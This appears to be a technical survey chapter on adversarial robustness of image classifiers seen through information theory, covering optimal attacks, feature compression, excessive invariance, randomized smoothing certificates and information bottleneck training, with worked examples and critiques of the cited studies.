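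Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, define the strongest attack without reference to any classifier. The adversary knows both Y and X, and chooses a random δ that minimises

I(Y; X + δ), subject to an average squared size of δ of at most D.

The problem is provably convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Because the attack removes information from the input itself, it lowers the limit for every classifier that reads the input.

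Yi and colleagues first solve the case where Y is a number instead of a class label. Let Y be Gaussian with variance 1, let X be Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, and let D also be 0.25. They prove that the best δ is also Gaussian and is correlated with both Y and the noise. The following results come from solving their equations for this case and comparing the solution with weaker adversaries that have the same budget.

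| Perturbation | Information left about Y |
|---|---|
| None | 1.16 bits |
| Independent random noise | 0.79 bits |
| Best attack by someone who sees only X | 0.74 bits |
| Best attack by someone who also knows Y | 0.32 bits |

Seeing X hardly helps an adversary, who gains much more from knowing Y. If Y and the noise are drawn as perpendicular arrows of lengths 1 and 0.5, X is the diagonal. The information is −log₂ sin θ, where θ is the angle between X and Y, here 26.6 degrees. An adversary who knows both components can move the tip of X in any direction, and a move of length 0.5 is enough to double the angle. At 90 degrees no information would remain. Reaching that angle requires subtracting Y entirely, which takes a budget of 1 in squared length. An adversary who sees only X has to cancel all of X, which takes 1.25.

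The same difference appears with binary data, which Yi and colleagues also analyse. To erase a fair bit from one copy with 10% noise, an adversary who knows Y must flip the copy 40% of the time, and only when it is correct. An adversary who sees only the copy must flip it half the time.

These results do not apply directly to robust accuracy, because D limits the perturbation's average size, not its size on each input. A Gaussian δ is occasionally very large, so the minimum information under an average budget is not a valid lower bound for an adversary with a strict budget of the same size.

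Yi and colleagues then ask what happens when the input contains redundant copies of Y. In the simplest case of their theorem, the input consists of n exact copies of one Gaussian number with variance 1. The least information an attack can leave is

½ log₂(n/D) bits,

as long as D is below n, and zero otherwise. With D = 0.25, one copy keeps 1 bit and nine copies keep 2.58 bits. In a simulation with 50 unknown numbers and more measurements than unknowns, they report that the minimum rose by about a third when the number of measurements increased from 55 to 95.

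They take this as support for feature compression, the hypothesis that networks are easy to attack because they rely on only a small part of the features that separate the classes. The theorem shows that using more copies helps against a fixed total budget. But ℓ∞ attacks on images can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, so the total budget grows with the size of the image. If D is 0.25 for each copy, the formula gives 1 bit however many copies there are.

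### Many weak features

Many features can also be a weakness if each of them says little about the label. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2022), in *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution*, study an adversary who may change k of d features by any amount. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature is

Xᵢ = cY/√d + noise,

with independent noise from a known distribution. The signal in each feature shrinks as d grows, at just the rate that keeps the Bayes error constant. For Gaussian noise of variance 1, the Bayes error is Q(c), or 2.3% when c is 2.

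They prove that the outcome changes abruptly around k = √d. If k grows more slowly than √d by a factor of some fixed power of d, a suitable classifier's robust error approaches the Bayes error, as if there were no adversary. If k grows faster than √d by such a factor, the robust error of every classifier approaches at least 50%.

The attack behind the second half knows Y and uses randomness. Let p₊ and p₋ be the probability densities of a feature under the two labels. If Y is +1, the adversary keeps a value x with probability

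min(1, p₋(x)/p₊(x))

and otherwise replaces it with zero. If Y is −1, p₊ and p₋ trade places. The surviving values are then equally common under both labels, and so are the zeros, so the perturbed features carry no information about Y. If the attack would need more than k changes, the adversary leaves the input alone.

The two densities nearly coincide, so the adversary seldom has to change a feature. With Gaussian noise, it changes each feature with probability about 0.8c/√d, or about 0.8c√d features on average. For 10,000 features and c = 2, that is about 160 features. A budget of 200, or 2% of the features, is almost always enough to erase the information about a label that the best classifier could otherwise predict with 97.7% accuracy.

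For smaller budgets, Delgosha and colleagues construct a classifier that withstands the adversary. Without an attack, the best rule adds up log(p₊(x)/p₋(x)) over all features. With Gaussian noise, an adversary could overturn this sum by making one feature very large. Their classifier therefore discards the k largest and k smallest terms before adding the rest. They prove that changing k features then shifts the total by at most 8k times the largest original term. That term shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d, so the shift disappears as d grows.

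This half of the theorem gives only a weak guarantee at ordinary values of d. With 10,000 features and c = 2, the bound allows ten changed features to shift the total by about 13, while the total favours the right label by only 8 on average. The classifier may do much better than the bound, but the proof guarantees near-perfect protection only when d is far larger.

The threshold is low because each feature is weak. If each feature were a copy of Y with 10% noise, as in the nine-copies example, the adversary would have to reduce every copy's reliability from 90% to 50%. That takes about 0.4n flips for n copies, a fixed share of the input. With the weak features of Delgosha and colleagues, the share the adversary must change falls towards zero as the number of features grows.

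## The case that discarding information makes networks fragile

A network can misclassify a perturbed image even when the image still clearly shows its class. Several research groups attribute such errors to the information that networks ignore, and they describe two faults. In feature compression, a network responds to only a few of the differences between classes, so a small change along those few alters its output. In excessive invariance, the network's output stays the same when the true class changes, because the network ignores the features that changed.

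### The feature compression hypothesis

A network that classifies handwritten digits reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. In *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) assume that all classifiers base their decisions on a representation T with far fewer dimensions than the input. They argue that such a classifier can withstand large random noise but must be vulnerable to much smaller adversarial perturbations.

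Their simplest theorem covers T = AX, where A is a random matrix that reduces d dimensions to m. A change to the input affects T only through its component in A's m-dimensional row space. For the difference between two typical inputs, this component is about √(m/d) times as long as the whole difference. An adversary can apply this component alone, which for d = 784 and m = 10 is about 11% of the full length. Random noise has no such advantage, because most of it lies in directions that don't affect T.

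The theorem holds without any loss of information about the label Y. Xie and colleagues assume that inputs from different classes never share a representation T, so T identifies Y on unperturbed inputs. Fano's inequality therefore allows perfect clean accuracy.

*Trust but Verify*, a longer account by Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019), calls the property "feature compression" and describes fragility as its unavoidable consequence. But a representation can be very small and still robust. Suppose inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, as both papers assume. For a choice between cats and dogs, let T be the distance from the input to the nearest possible dog, minus the distance to the nearest possible cat. The sign of this single number gives the right answer under every perturbation shorter than r. Computing only a few numbers therefore does not by itself make a network fragile,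 because fragility depends on which numbers it computes.

Both papers also propose a defence that finds the valid input of the predicted class closest to the received input. A large distance between the two inputs indicates an attack. This defence requires a good model of what each class can look like, which is itself hard to build.

### Random points with one class each

*Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares a network with the most robust classifier for the same data. ICLR published a version in 2026.

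Their first theorem concerns d points in d dimensions, each its own class, with coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Two points are typically √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point withstands perturbations up to about half that distance, √(d/2). For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 39.

The network in the theorem is linear and has one output per class. At each of the d points, it outputs exactly 1 for the right class and exactly 0 for every other class. Gao and colleagues prove that a perturbation of constant length can change this network's answer, however large d is.

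The proof uses the QR decomposition of the matrix whose columns are the points. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. One can compute the decomposition point by point, splitting each point into a linear combination of the earlier points and a part perpendicular to all of them. For the last point, the perpendicular part lies along q_d, the last column of Q, and has length |R_dd|, where R_dd is the bottom right entry of R.

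The output for the last class has to be zero at the other d − 1 points. Its weights must therefore be perpendicular to all of them, and q_d is the only direction left. Since the output must also be 1 at the last point, it has to be

f_d(x) = (q_d · x) / R_dd.

Subtracting R_dd q_d from the last point reduces this output from 1 to 0. The point has a length of about √d, but its component along one fixed direction is a standard normal number, so R_dd has an average absolute value of 0.8 in any dimension.

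To make the network choose another class, the adversary also changes the point along the second-to-last column of Q, which raises the previous class's output from 0 to 1. The combined change has a root-mean-square length of 2. Slightly more than half of it changes the answer, so the network typically fails at a length of about 1, whereas the nearest-point classifier would withstand a change of length 39. The order of the points is arbitrary, so the same argument applies to each point.

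### Compression without a loss of information

The network in this theorem loses no information before it chooses a class. Its d outputs are an invertible function of the d input values, so I(Y;T) = I(Y;X). The theorem also rules out a hidden layer with fewer than d linear neurons, because the d outputs could not then be independent.

The compression is geometric, in that the network's decision depends on directions in which the point has only a small component, and not on the much larger differences in other directions. A better final step could recover the input from the same d outputs and pick the nearest point, which would be as robust as possible.

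Much also depends on the demand that wrong outputs be exactly zero. If each output may include a constant, the nearest-point classifier is itself a linear network. The point p_j nearest to x is the one with the largest value of

p_j · x − ‖p_j‖²/2.

This network classifies the same points perfectly and is the more robust of the two. Its wrong outputs are smaller than the right one, which is all that accuracy requires. The theorem therefore shows that fitting particular target values makes a linear network fragile, but it does not show whether ordinary training leads to such a fit. Gao and colleagues say their experiments with trained networks support the assumption.

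### Trained linear networks

Most of those experiments use a different problem with many points per class. Each point is a sum of the same d random vectors, each multiplied by a sign, +1 or −1. The label is the last sign. This gives 2ᵈ points in two classes, and the gap between the classes still grows like √d.

If a linear network's outputs are exactly +1 and −1 at all these points, they cannot depend on the other signs, so the network uses only the part of the last vector perpendicular to all the others. If this part has length R_dd, a perturbation slightly longer than R_dd changes the answer. This network discards information, because two outputs cannot identify the whole input, but it keeps the full bit about the label.

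Gao and colleagues trained linear networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on this problem in 12 dimensions. They measured the ratio of each network's robustness to the length of the last vector. That length is the size of the perturbation the best classifier withstands if the nearest point of the other class differs only in its last sign. Of 50 runs, 20 reached perfect training accuracy, and in 18 of these the weights pointed close to the predicted direction. The ratio averaged 0.36 in those 18 runs, compared with a predicted 0.33.

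This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving out networks with other weights removes the cases most likely to contradict the prediction. A separate set of ten accurate runs included one such case, with a measured ratio of 0.78 and a predicted 0.07. Perfect accuracy also seems to have been more common on easier problems. For a random 12-by-12 matrix, the predicted ratio would average about 0.24. Further runs in 7 to 17 dimensions matched the predictions well on average, but √d grows only 1.6-fold over that range.

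In this problem, however, linear networks are limited even if their outputs need not be exact. A flat boundary that separates two groups of points also separates all their weighted averages. Averaging over the other signs can often cancel everything in the last vector except its perpendicular part. The averages for the two classes are then only 2R_dd apart, so no flat boundary can protect every point against perturbations longer than R_dd. In the experiments, Gao and colleagues made the other vectors five times longer, which makes this cancellation easier. The nearest-point classifier avoids the limit because its boundary bends around individual points.

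Networks with ReLU units could also bend their decision boundaries, but training did not make them much more robust. In 12 dimensions, only about 33% of the difference between the classes lay along the direction the trained networks responded to most strongly. In 17 dimensions, attacks succeeded with perturbations about 15% as long as the last vector, as predicted from the angle between that vector and the gradient.

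### Digits and photographs

For networks in general, Gao and colleagues compare two ways of changing the difference between two class scores. One goes straight from an input to the nearest input of the other class, and the other follows the gradient. If θ is the angle between the straight path and the gradient, each step along the straight path changes the score difference by only cos θ times as much as a step along the gradient. If the gradient has roughly the same length everywhere, then

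attack length ≈ average |cos θ| × length of the straight path.

A small cosine means that the network responds mainly to directions that hardly separate the classes. One of the paper's theorems gives a cosine of order 1/√d by treating the gradients and the class difference as independent random vectors. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since training is supposed to align the gradients with class differences.

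To test the formula on handwritten digits, Gao and colleagues blocked out part of the upper stroke of five 7s until a network classified each one as a 1. They took half the length of this edit as the size of perturbation an ideal classifier would withstand. Attacks needed 25% to 82% of that size to fool the network. The formula's predictions were fairly close for four images, but for the fifth it predicted 35% and the attack needed 82%.

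For ImageNet, they paired four photographs of English springers with the closest photographs of Afghan hounds. The cosines sampled along the straight line between each pair never exceeded 0.02 in absolute value. The attacks were 5.8 to 5.9 long, or about 6% to 7% of half the distance between the photographs. The formula predicted the right order of magnitude, 3% to 8%, but its lowest prediction was for the photograph that needed the largest share. Since the four attacks were almost equally long, their length may have depended more on the attack's step size than on the photographs.

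The distance between two dog photographs is also a doubtful standard for robustness, because most of it comes from pose, lighting and background, which an ideal classifier should ignore. Gao and colleagues edited the 7s because differences in handwriting would similarly have distorted the comparison.

### The rival account: non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute networks' fragility to the data. Images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks are trained for accuracy, so they use these patterns along with robust ones. The researchers' experiment with relabelled images supports this account.

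Gao and colleagues object that a non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one. In their problem with random signs, the part of the last vector that the network uses predicts the label perfectly, but a small change reverses the prediction. That part forms a robust feature together with the rest of the vector, so removing it from the data would remove something a robust classifier needs. Similarly, in the nine-copies example, one copy predicts Y with 90% accuracy but fails after a single flip, while the majority of all nine usually stays the same.

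They also cite a 2023 study by Li and others, in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were still fragile under stronger attacks. If that result holds, cleaning the data is not enough to make a network robust.

Robust features are difficult to separate from non-robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a way to build test images in which only robust features are useful. For each original image, the method starts from an unrelated image and changes it until a robust network represents it in nearly the same way as the original. The new image gets the original's label. This method defines robust features by what one network responds to, so the new images will lack any robust feature that the network ignores.

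The two accounts can both be right about how attacks work, since the relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain predictive patterns, and a compressed feature is also predictive. The accounts differ on whether a robust classifier could use these patterns as part of a larger one. In Gao and colleagues' artificial problems it can, but nobody knows the most robust classifier for photographs, so the question remains open there.

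### Different classes with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study the opposite failure, in which the input's true class changes but the activations at a chosen layer, and everything computed from them, stay the same.

In a simple case, a classifier has to decide which of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, a point lies on. If it measures length using only the first 99 coordinates, it is still almost always right, because one coordinate contributes little to the length of a typical point. But an adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the last coordinate, and the classifier's output will not change.

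To find such inputs for images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network whose input can be recovered from its output. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It keeps a and replaces b with b + g(a), where g is a small network. Subtracting g(a) restores b, even if g is not invertible. The final output has as many numbers as the image. Some of them, S, are the class scores, and the rest, U, are not used for classification. On ImageNet the network had an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

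They then combined the scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards:

x = F⁻¹(S from image A, U from image B).

The result looked like image B, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as image A. This worked for almost any pair of images. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 when they used gradient steps to adjust one image until its scores nearly matched those of another.

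These inputs can also count as ordinary adversarial examples, because each one is a changed version of image B that still looks like B but receives A's label. However, the change from B need not be small, so the experiment does not measure the network's robust accuracy at any particular perturbation budget.

### Training against excessive invariance

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective. Because their network is invertible, S and U together contain all the information in the image:

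I(Y;X) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;U|S).

Ordinary training increases only I(Y;S). Once the scores identify the label on the training data, the last term is zero and training cannot increase I(Y;S) further. U may still contain the same information about the label. On handwritten digits, a separate classifier that read only U had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the scores.

Their new objective penalises this duplication. A second classifier learns to predict Y from U, while the network learns to make that prediction fail:

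loss = log loss from S − log loss from U.

The network minimises this quantity and the second classifier maximises it. An additional term encourages S and U to be independent.

They prove a guarantee for the case where U contains no information about Y. It requires that the adversary add no such information to U. It also requires that S not become more informative about Y once U is known, as can happen when one part of an input encrypts the other. Since I(Y;U) is then zero, the chain rule gives

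I(Y;X̃) = I(Y;S|U) ≤ I(Y;S).

The data processing inequality gives the reverse inequality, so the scores contain as much information about the label as the altered input does. The printed theorem states that they contain as much as the original input, but the proof only shows this for the altered input, which may contain less.

Training did not fully meet the main condition. The error of the classifier reading U rose to 27.7%, while the error of the scores stayed at 0.38%. By Fano's inequality, a 27.7% error on ten equally common digits means that U still contained at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits about the label. Even so, swapping U between images now mostly changed a digit's style rather than its class.

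Jacobsen and colleagues also tested the objective on digits with an easy hint about the class. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the class. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture. The test images had no hint pixel in the first version and had textures unrelated to the digits in the second. The table shows the error rates.

| Hint during training | ResNet | Invertible network, usual objective | Invertible network, new objective |
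|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

All the networks had near-zero training error. The new objective helped considerably, but error rates of 35% and 60% are still very high for a task the same kind of network solves almost perfectly without hints.

### When robustness training causes invariance

Making a network less sensitive can make it too invariant. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that two perturbations of the same size in pixel space can look very different to a person. One may be invisible noise, while the other may replace a small bird with a pineapple. A network trained to ignore every perturbation up to that size will also ignore some changes of class.

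They created such changes for handwritten digits. For each image, their method found the closest training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, then moved the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people labelled the results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

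The next table shows how often networks agreed with people on automatically generated images whose class had changed. Binary-ABS is a defence that models what each digit looks like.

| Network | A few pixels changed (about 26 on average) | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

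Each column covers only a few dozen images, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing budgets, and agreement with people fell as the budget grew.

Certified accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. One defence had a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation budget of 0.4. On the automatic images, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63%. On the handmade images, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the true class.

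A network can learn such invariance only if the data contain what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset and hardly changes under small perturbations, but people do not recognise digits by counting pixels. Adding shifted and rotated images during training improved agreement with people, though the networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

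The budgets here are far larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict on other images once networks can withstand larger perturbations. They also argue that a better distance measure would be hard to find, because a measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification task.

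### How much of image space a class occupies

If a network ignores most directions in image space, the set of images it assigns to a class extends along all of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that this is why every image lies close to every class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. After repeating this many times, they measured the dimension of the resulting set of images as

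(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along the set's principal directions. The result is k if the images vary equally in k directions and in no others.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of one class have a dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust ones. Most of the generated images looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

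This can be true even though it seems to conflict with the finding that robustness training makes networks more invariant, because the two studies examined different inputs. Tramèr and colleagues made limited changes to real digits, while Salvatore and colleagues explored the whole image space, nearly all of which looks like noise to a person. A network can become less likely to classify noise as a cat and also more likely to keep classifying a digit as a 3 after it has been changed into a 5.

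The correlation does not show that high dimension causes fragility. Random noise has almost the full dimension, so if a network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the generated images will automatically have a high dimension. The 90% threshold also disadvantages robust networks, which typically assign only 60–70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more.

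### Limits for a fixed feature extractor

A stricter test is to fix the early layers of a network and ask how robust any classifier built on top of them could be. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, derive such limits for two classes. Let f be the fixed layers, and let u and v be inputs from different classes. They are in conflict if the adversary can move both, within the budget, to inputs with the same representation:

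f(u + δ) = f(v + δ′).

Any later layer then receives the same numbers for u and v, so the network must misclassify at least one of them. A classifier that answers at random can be right on each some of the time, but its two probabilities of being right cannot add up to more than 1.

Bhagoji and colleagues draw a graph with a line between every two conflicting inputs and compute the lowest possible loss from it. If the inputs are equally likely, one can find the minimum robust error by pairing off as many conflicting inputs as possible, using each input at most once. Each pair causes at least one error, so 100 inputs with 20 such pairs have a minimum robust error of 20%.

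If f is injective, equal representations mean equal inputs, so f adds no conflicts. For a linear layer and an ℓ2 budget, the smallest budget that creates a conflict between u and v is half the length of v − u after removing its component in the layer's null space.

This formula separates the two problems that Gao and colleagues studied. In the problem with one class per point, the d outputs form an invertible layer, so they add no limit beyond the data's own. The fragility comes entirely from choosing the largest output. In the problem with random signs, the network's two outputs respond to a single direction. The closest pair of opposite inputs then conflicts at a budget of R_dd, and no later layer can repair this. The outputs still identify the label of every unperturbed point, so I(Y;T) is not reduced.

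Information that seems almost redundant on clean inputs can therefore be essential under attack. If a layer in the nine-copies example keeps only three copies, the Bayes error rises from 0.09% to 2.8%. If an adversary can also flip one of those three, the optimal robust error is 27.1%, compared with 0.83% for a classifier that reads all nine.

Nonlinear layers can create conflicts in more complicated ways. A ReLU unit outputs 0 for every negative input, so it removes the differences between them. Bhagoji and colleagues give an example with two such units and the inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5). Without the layer, the adversary needs a budget of about 6.02 to make the inputs identical. With it, a budget of 5 is enough, because the adversary can move the inputs to (4, 0) and (4, −5), and the layer maps both to (4, 0).

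For larger networks, they search for conflicts by solving a series of simpler problems, one for each pattern of active ReLU units. The search may miss conflicts, but the ones it finds give a valid lower bound on the loss. On pairs of classes from two sets of small greyscale images, the first fully connected layer raised the minimum loss, and the ReLU units that followed raised the loss significantly further. Narrower layers raised it more, and adversarially trained layers raised it less. Linear convolutional layers did not raise it, because they had more outputs than inputs.

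These experiments support the view that discarding information can limit robustness, but only for small networks. The method is too slow for modern image networks and does not handle attention layers. A layer that adds no conflicts may also help little in practice, since a robust classifier on top of it can exist but be very hard to learn.

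## The case that discarding information protects a network

If one layer of a network gives the same output for an input X and an adversarially perturbed input X + δ, the perturbation cannot affect any later layer or the network's answer. A layer that discards part of its input may therefore discard the perturbation too. The argument is clearest when random noise does the discarding, because noise limits how much information about δ can reach later layers, whatever the network computes.

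### Data processing as a limit on the adversary

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, apply the data processing inequality to the adversary instead of the label. Suppose a network adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value before doing anything else. The noisy versions of x and x + δ then form two overlapping round clouds. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how well samples distinguish two distributions, is

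‖δ‖² / 2σ² nats,

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. Data processing holds for divergences as well as for mutual information, so no later layer can increase this number.

With σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.25, the divergence is 0.125 nats. To convert this into probabilities, Pinot and colleagues use the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Later layers cannot increase this distance either, and for the two clouds it is

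2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Here it equals 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or 0.197. No output probability of the network can move by more than about 0.20, however many layers follow and however well the adversary knows their weights. The adversary must choose δ before the network draws the noise, though.

The same limit can be expressed in bits. If the adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether to add δ, the noisy input carries only 0.044 bits of information about the toss, and the best guess of how it landed is right 59.9% of the time.

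An attack of this length can therefore raise the noisy classifier's error rate by at most 19.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5.

The guarantee is pessimistic for a classifier that is nearly always right. If the noisy classifier errs 1% of the time without an attack, the total variation bound allows an error of 20.7% under an attack of length 0.25 at σ = 0.5. A second bound they prove, which uses Rényi divergences, allows only 4.0%. The exact worst case is 3.4%.

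### From noise to a certificate

Randomized smoothing returns a base network's most frequent answer over many noisy copies of x. It uses this limit to prove robustness for individual inputs. If the most frequent answer has probability 0.90 and an attack can't move any probability by more than 0.20, that answer still has probability at least 0.70 after the attack and remains the most frequent.

Cohen and colleagues replaced the general limit with the exact worst case for each p. Among all the base networks that give an answer with probability p at x, the easiest to attack has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that network, the probability falls to

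Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius. The table compares it at σ = 0.5 with the radii that follow from the two cruder measures.

| p | Radius from the divergence | Radius from total variation | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
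| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The certificates improved in a similar way. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026), the first ones came from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random output may reveal about one person's data. They were valid but loose, as were later ones based on Rényi divergence. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a newer form of differential privacy to derive certificates as strong as the tighter ones found by other methods, and extends them to defences whose later steps adapt to earlier ones.

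Sampling gives only a lower confidence limit on p, which caps the certified radius. At σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the largest certifiable radius is 1.23 if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, and 1.91 if all of 100,000 do. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certification usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. They also show that certified accuracy drops sharply if the base network has trained only on clean images. The theorem holds for any network, but it certifies little if the network classifies noisy images poorly.

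One remedy is to remove the noise before classifying. The denoiser is another layer after the noise, so the certificate covers it too. Denoising cannot add information about the label, but it can make the remaining information easier to use, as with the noisy photographs of Turgeman and Tirer.

### What the noise costs

Adding noise to an image obscures its label as well as the perturbation. For two equally likely images of different classes that lie a distance of 1 apart, the image without noise determines the label, which carries 1 bit of information. After adding noise with σ = 0.5, about 0.49 bits of that information remain, and the best guess from one noisy copy is wrong 15.9% of the time.

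The vote is more accurate than classifying a single noisy copy because it combines many copies of the same image. For each image, 84.1% of the noisy copies are classified correctly, so the vote is always right. The certified radius is exactly 0.5, half the distance between the images, and no classifier could improve on it. In this example, smoothing requires more computation but doesn't reduce accuracy. It does reduce accuracy when a dog image lies close to many cat images, because most of its noisy copies then look like cats and the vote is wrong.

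How much label information must noise destroy in general? For a bit that flips at random, a strong data processing inequality gives a fixed factor by which information shrinks. Gaussian noise has no such factor below 1, because the classes might be so far apart that the noise hardly matters. Dohmatob (2020), in *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption*, replaces the factor with a curve. Suppose two classes are equally common and their total variation distance is t, so that the Bayes error without noise is (1 − t)/2. Let a be the root-mean-square distance of the inputs from some central point. The Bayes error after the noise is then at least

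½ [1 − t(2Φ(a/(σ√t)) − 1)].

For the two images above, t is 1 and a is 0.5, and the formula gives the exact answer of 15.9%.

The formula gives a much weaker bound in high dimensions. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image varies with a standard deviation of 0.25, a is about 13.9. With t = 1 and σ = 0.5, the lower bound on error is practically zero, because typical images lie far apart compared with the noise and the theorem covers the case where all of this distance helps separate the classes.

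Dohmatob obtains a stronger result by concentrating the noise in the directions in which the data vary. Suppose the class averages nearly coincide and the inputs vary equally in only ten directions, roughly the dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured for one class of natural images. Noise with four times the total variance of the data then forces an error of at least 5.7%, even if the classes were perfectly separable before the noise was added. If the data varied equally in all 3,072 directions, the bound would again be close to zero. These bounds apply to a guess from one noisy copy, so they limit the average p, and therefore the certified radii, more directly than they limit the accuracy of the vote.

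Dimension causes a more practical problem when the budget is measured in ℓ∞. A change of 4/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.87 in a 32-by-32 colour image and 6.1 in a 224-by-224 one. Certifying those lengths with p = 0.99 requires a σ of 0.37 for the small image and 2.6 for the large one, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Averaging the large image over blocks of 7 by 7 pixels reduces the noise to 0.37, so broad shapes survive as well as they do in the small image, but details a few pixels wide are mostly lost.

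Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, point out that large certified radii need a large noise level σ, which lowers accuracy at small radii, and that the best σ varies widely between images. If the network chose σ freely for each input, an adversary could change the choice by perturbing the input. Sun et al. prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant within the certified region. Their method therefore uses one smoothed network to select σ and a second to classify the image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, this improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75. It requires about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

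### Training with a bottleneck penalty

Smoothing discards information indiscriminately, whereas information bottleneck training is meant to keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. Many researchers hoped this would remove adversarial perturbations.

The obstacle is that neither I(X;T) nor I(Y;T) is computable for a large network. Alemi and others solved this in 2017 with the variational information bottleneck, which Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, describe and test. The network turns each input into a mean and a standard deviation for every neuron in one layer, then draws T from the resulting Gaussian. Training minimises

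E[−log q(y|t)] + β E[log (p(t|x) / q(t))].

Here β weights the information about the input, not the label as in the earlier formula. The first term is the log loss of the classifier q(y|t) that reads T, and it can never be less than H(Y|T). In the second, q(t) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. That term equals I(X;T) plus the divergence between the true distribution of T and the reference, so it is never less than I(X;T). For a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation s, it has the simple form

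½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats.

The bound can be loose. If a neuron has a mean of 2 for cats and −2 for dogs, with s = 1, the penalty is 2 nats, although the neuron carries at most 0.69 nats about the input. A later version, the conditional entropy bottleneck, uses a separate reference for each class. Its penalty in this example is zero because it penalises only information about the input beyond what the label provides.

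In 2020 Fischer and Alemi reported that networks trained with this second version withstood multi-step attacks better than adversarially trained ones, with no loss of accuracy on clean inputs, though nobody had a clear explanation at the time.

Korshunova and colleagues found that most of the apparent robustness came from testing with weak attacks. On handwritten digits, their bottleneck networks stayed above 10% accuracy, the level of chance, under the one-step attack at ε = 0.5. An adversary can turn every image gray at that ε, so the attack plainly missed perturbations that exist. At ε = 0.2, a 40-step attack drove accuracy to zero once they restarted it from enough random points.

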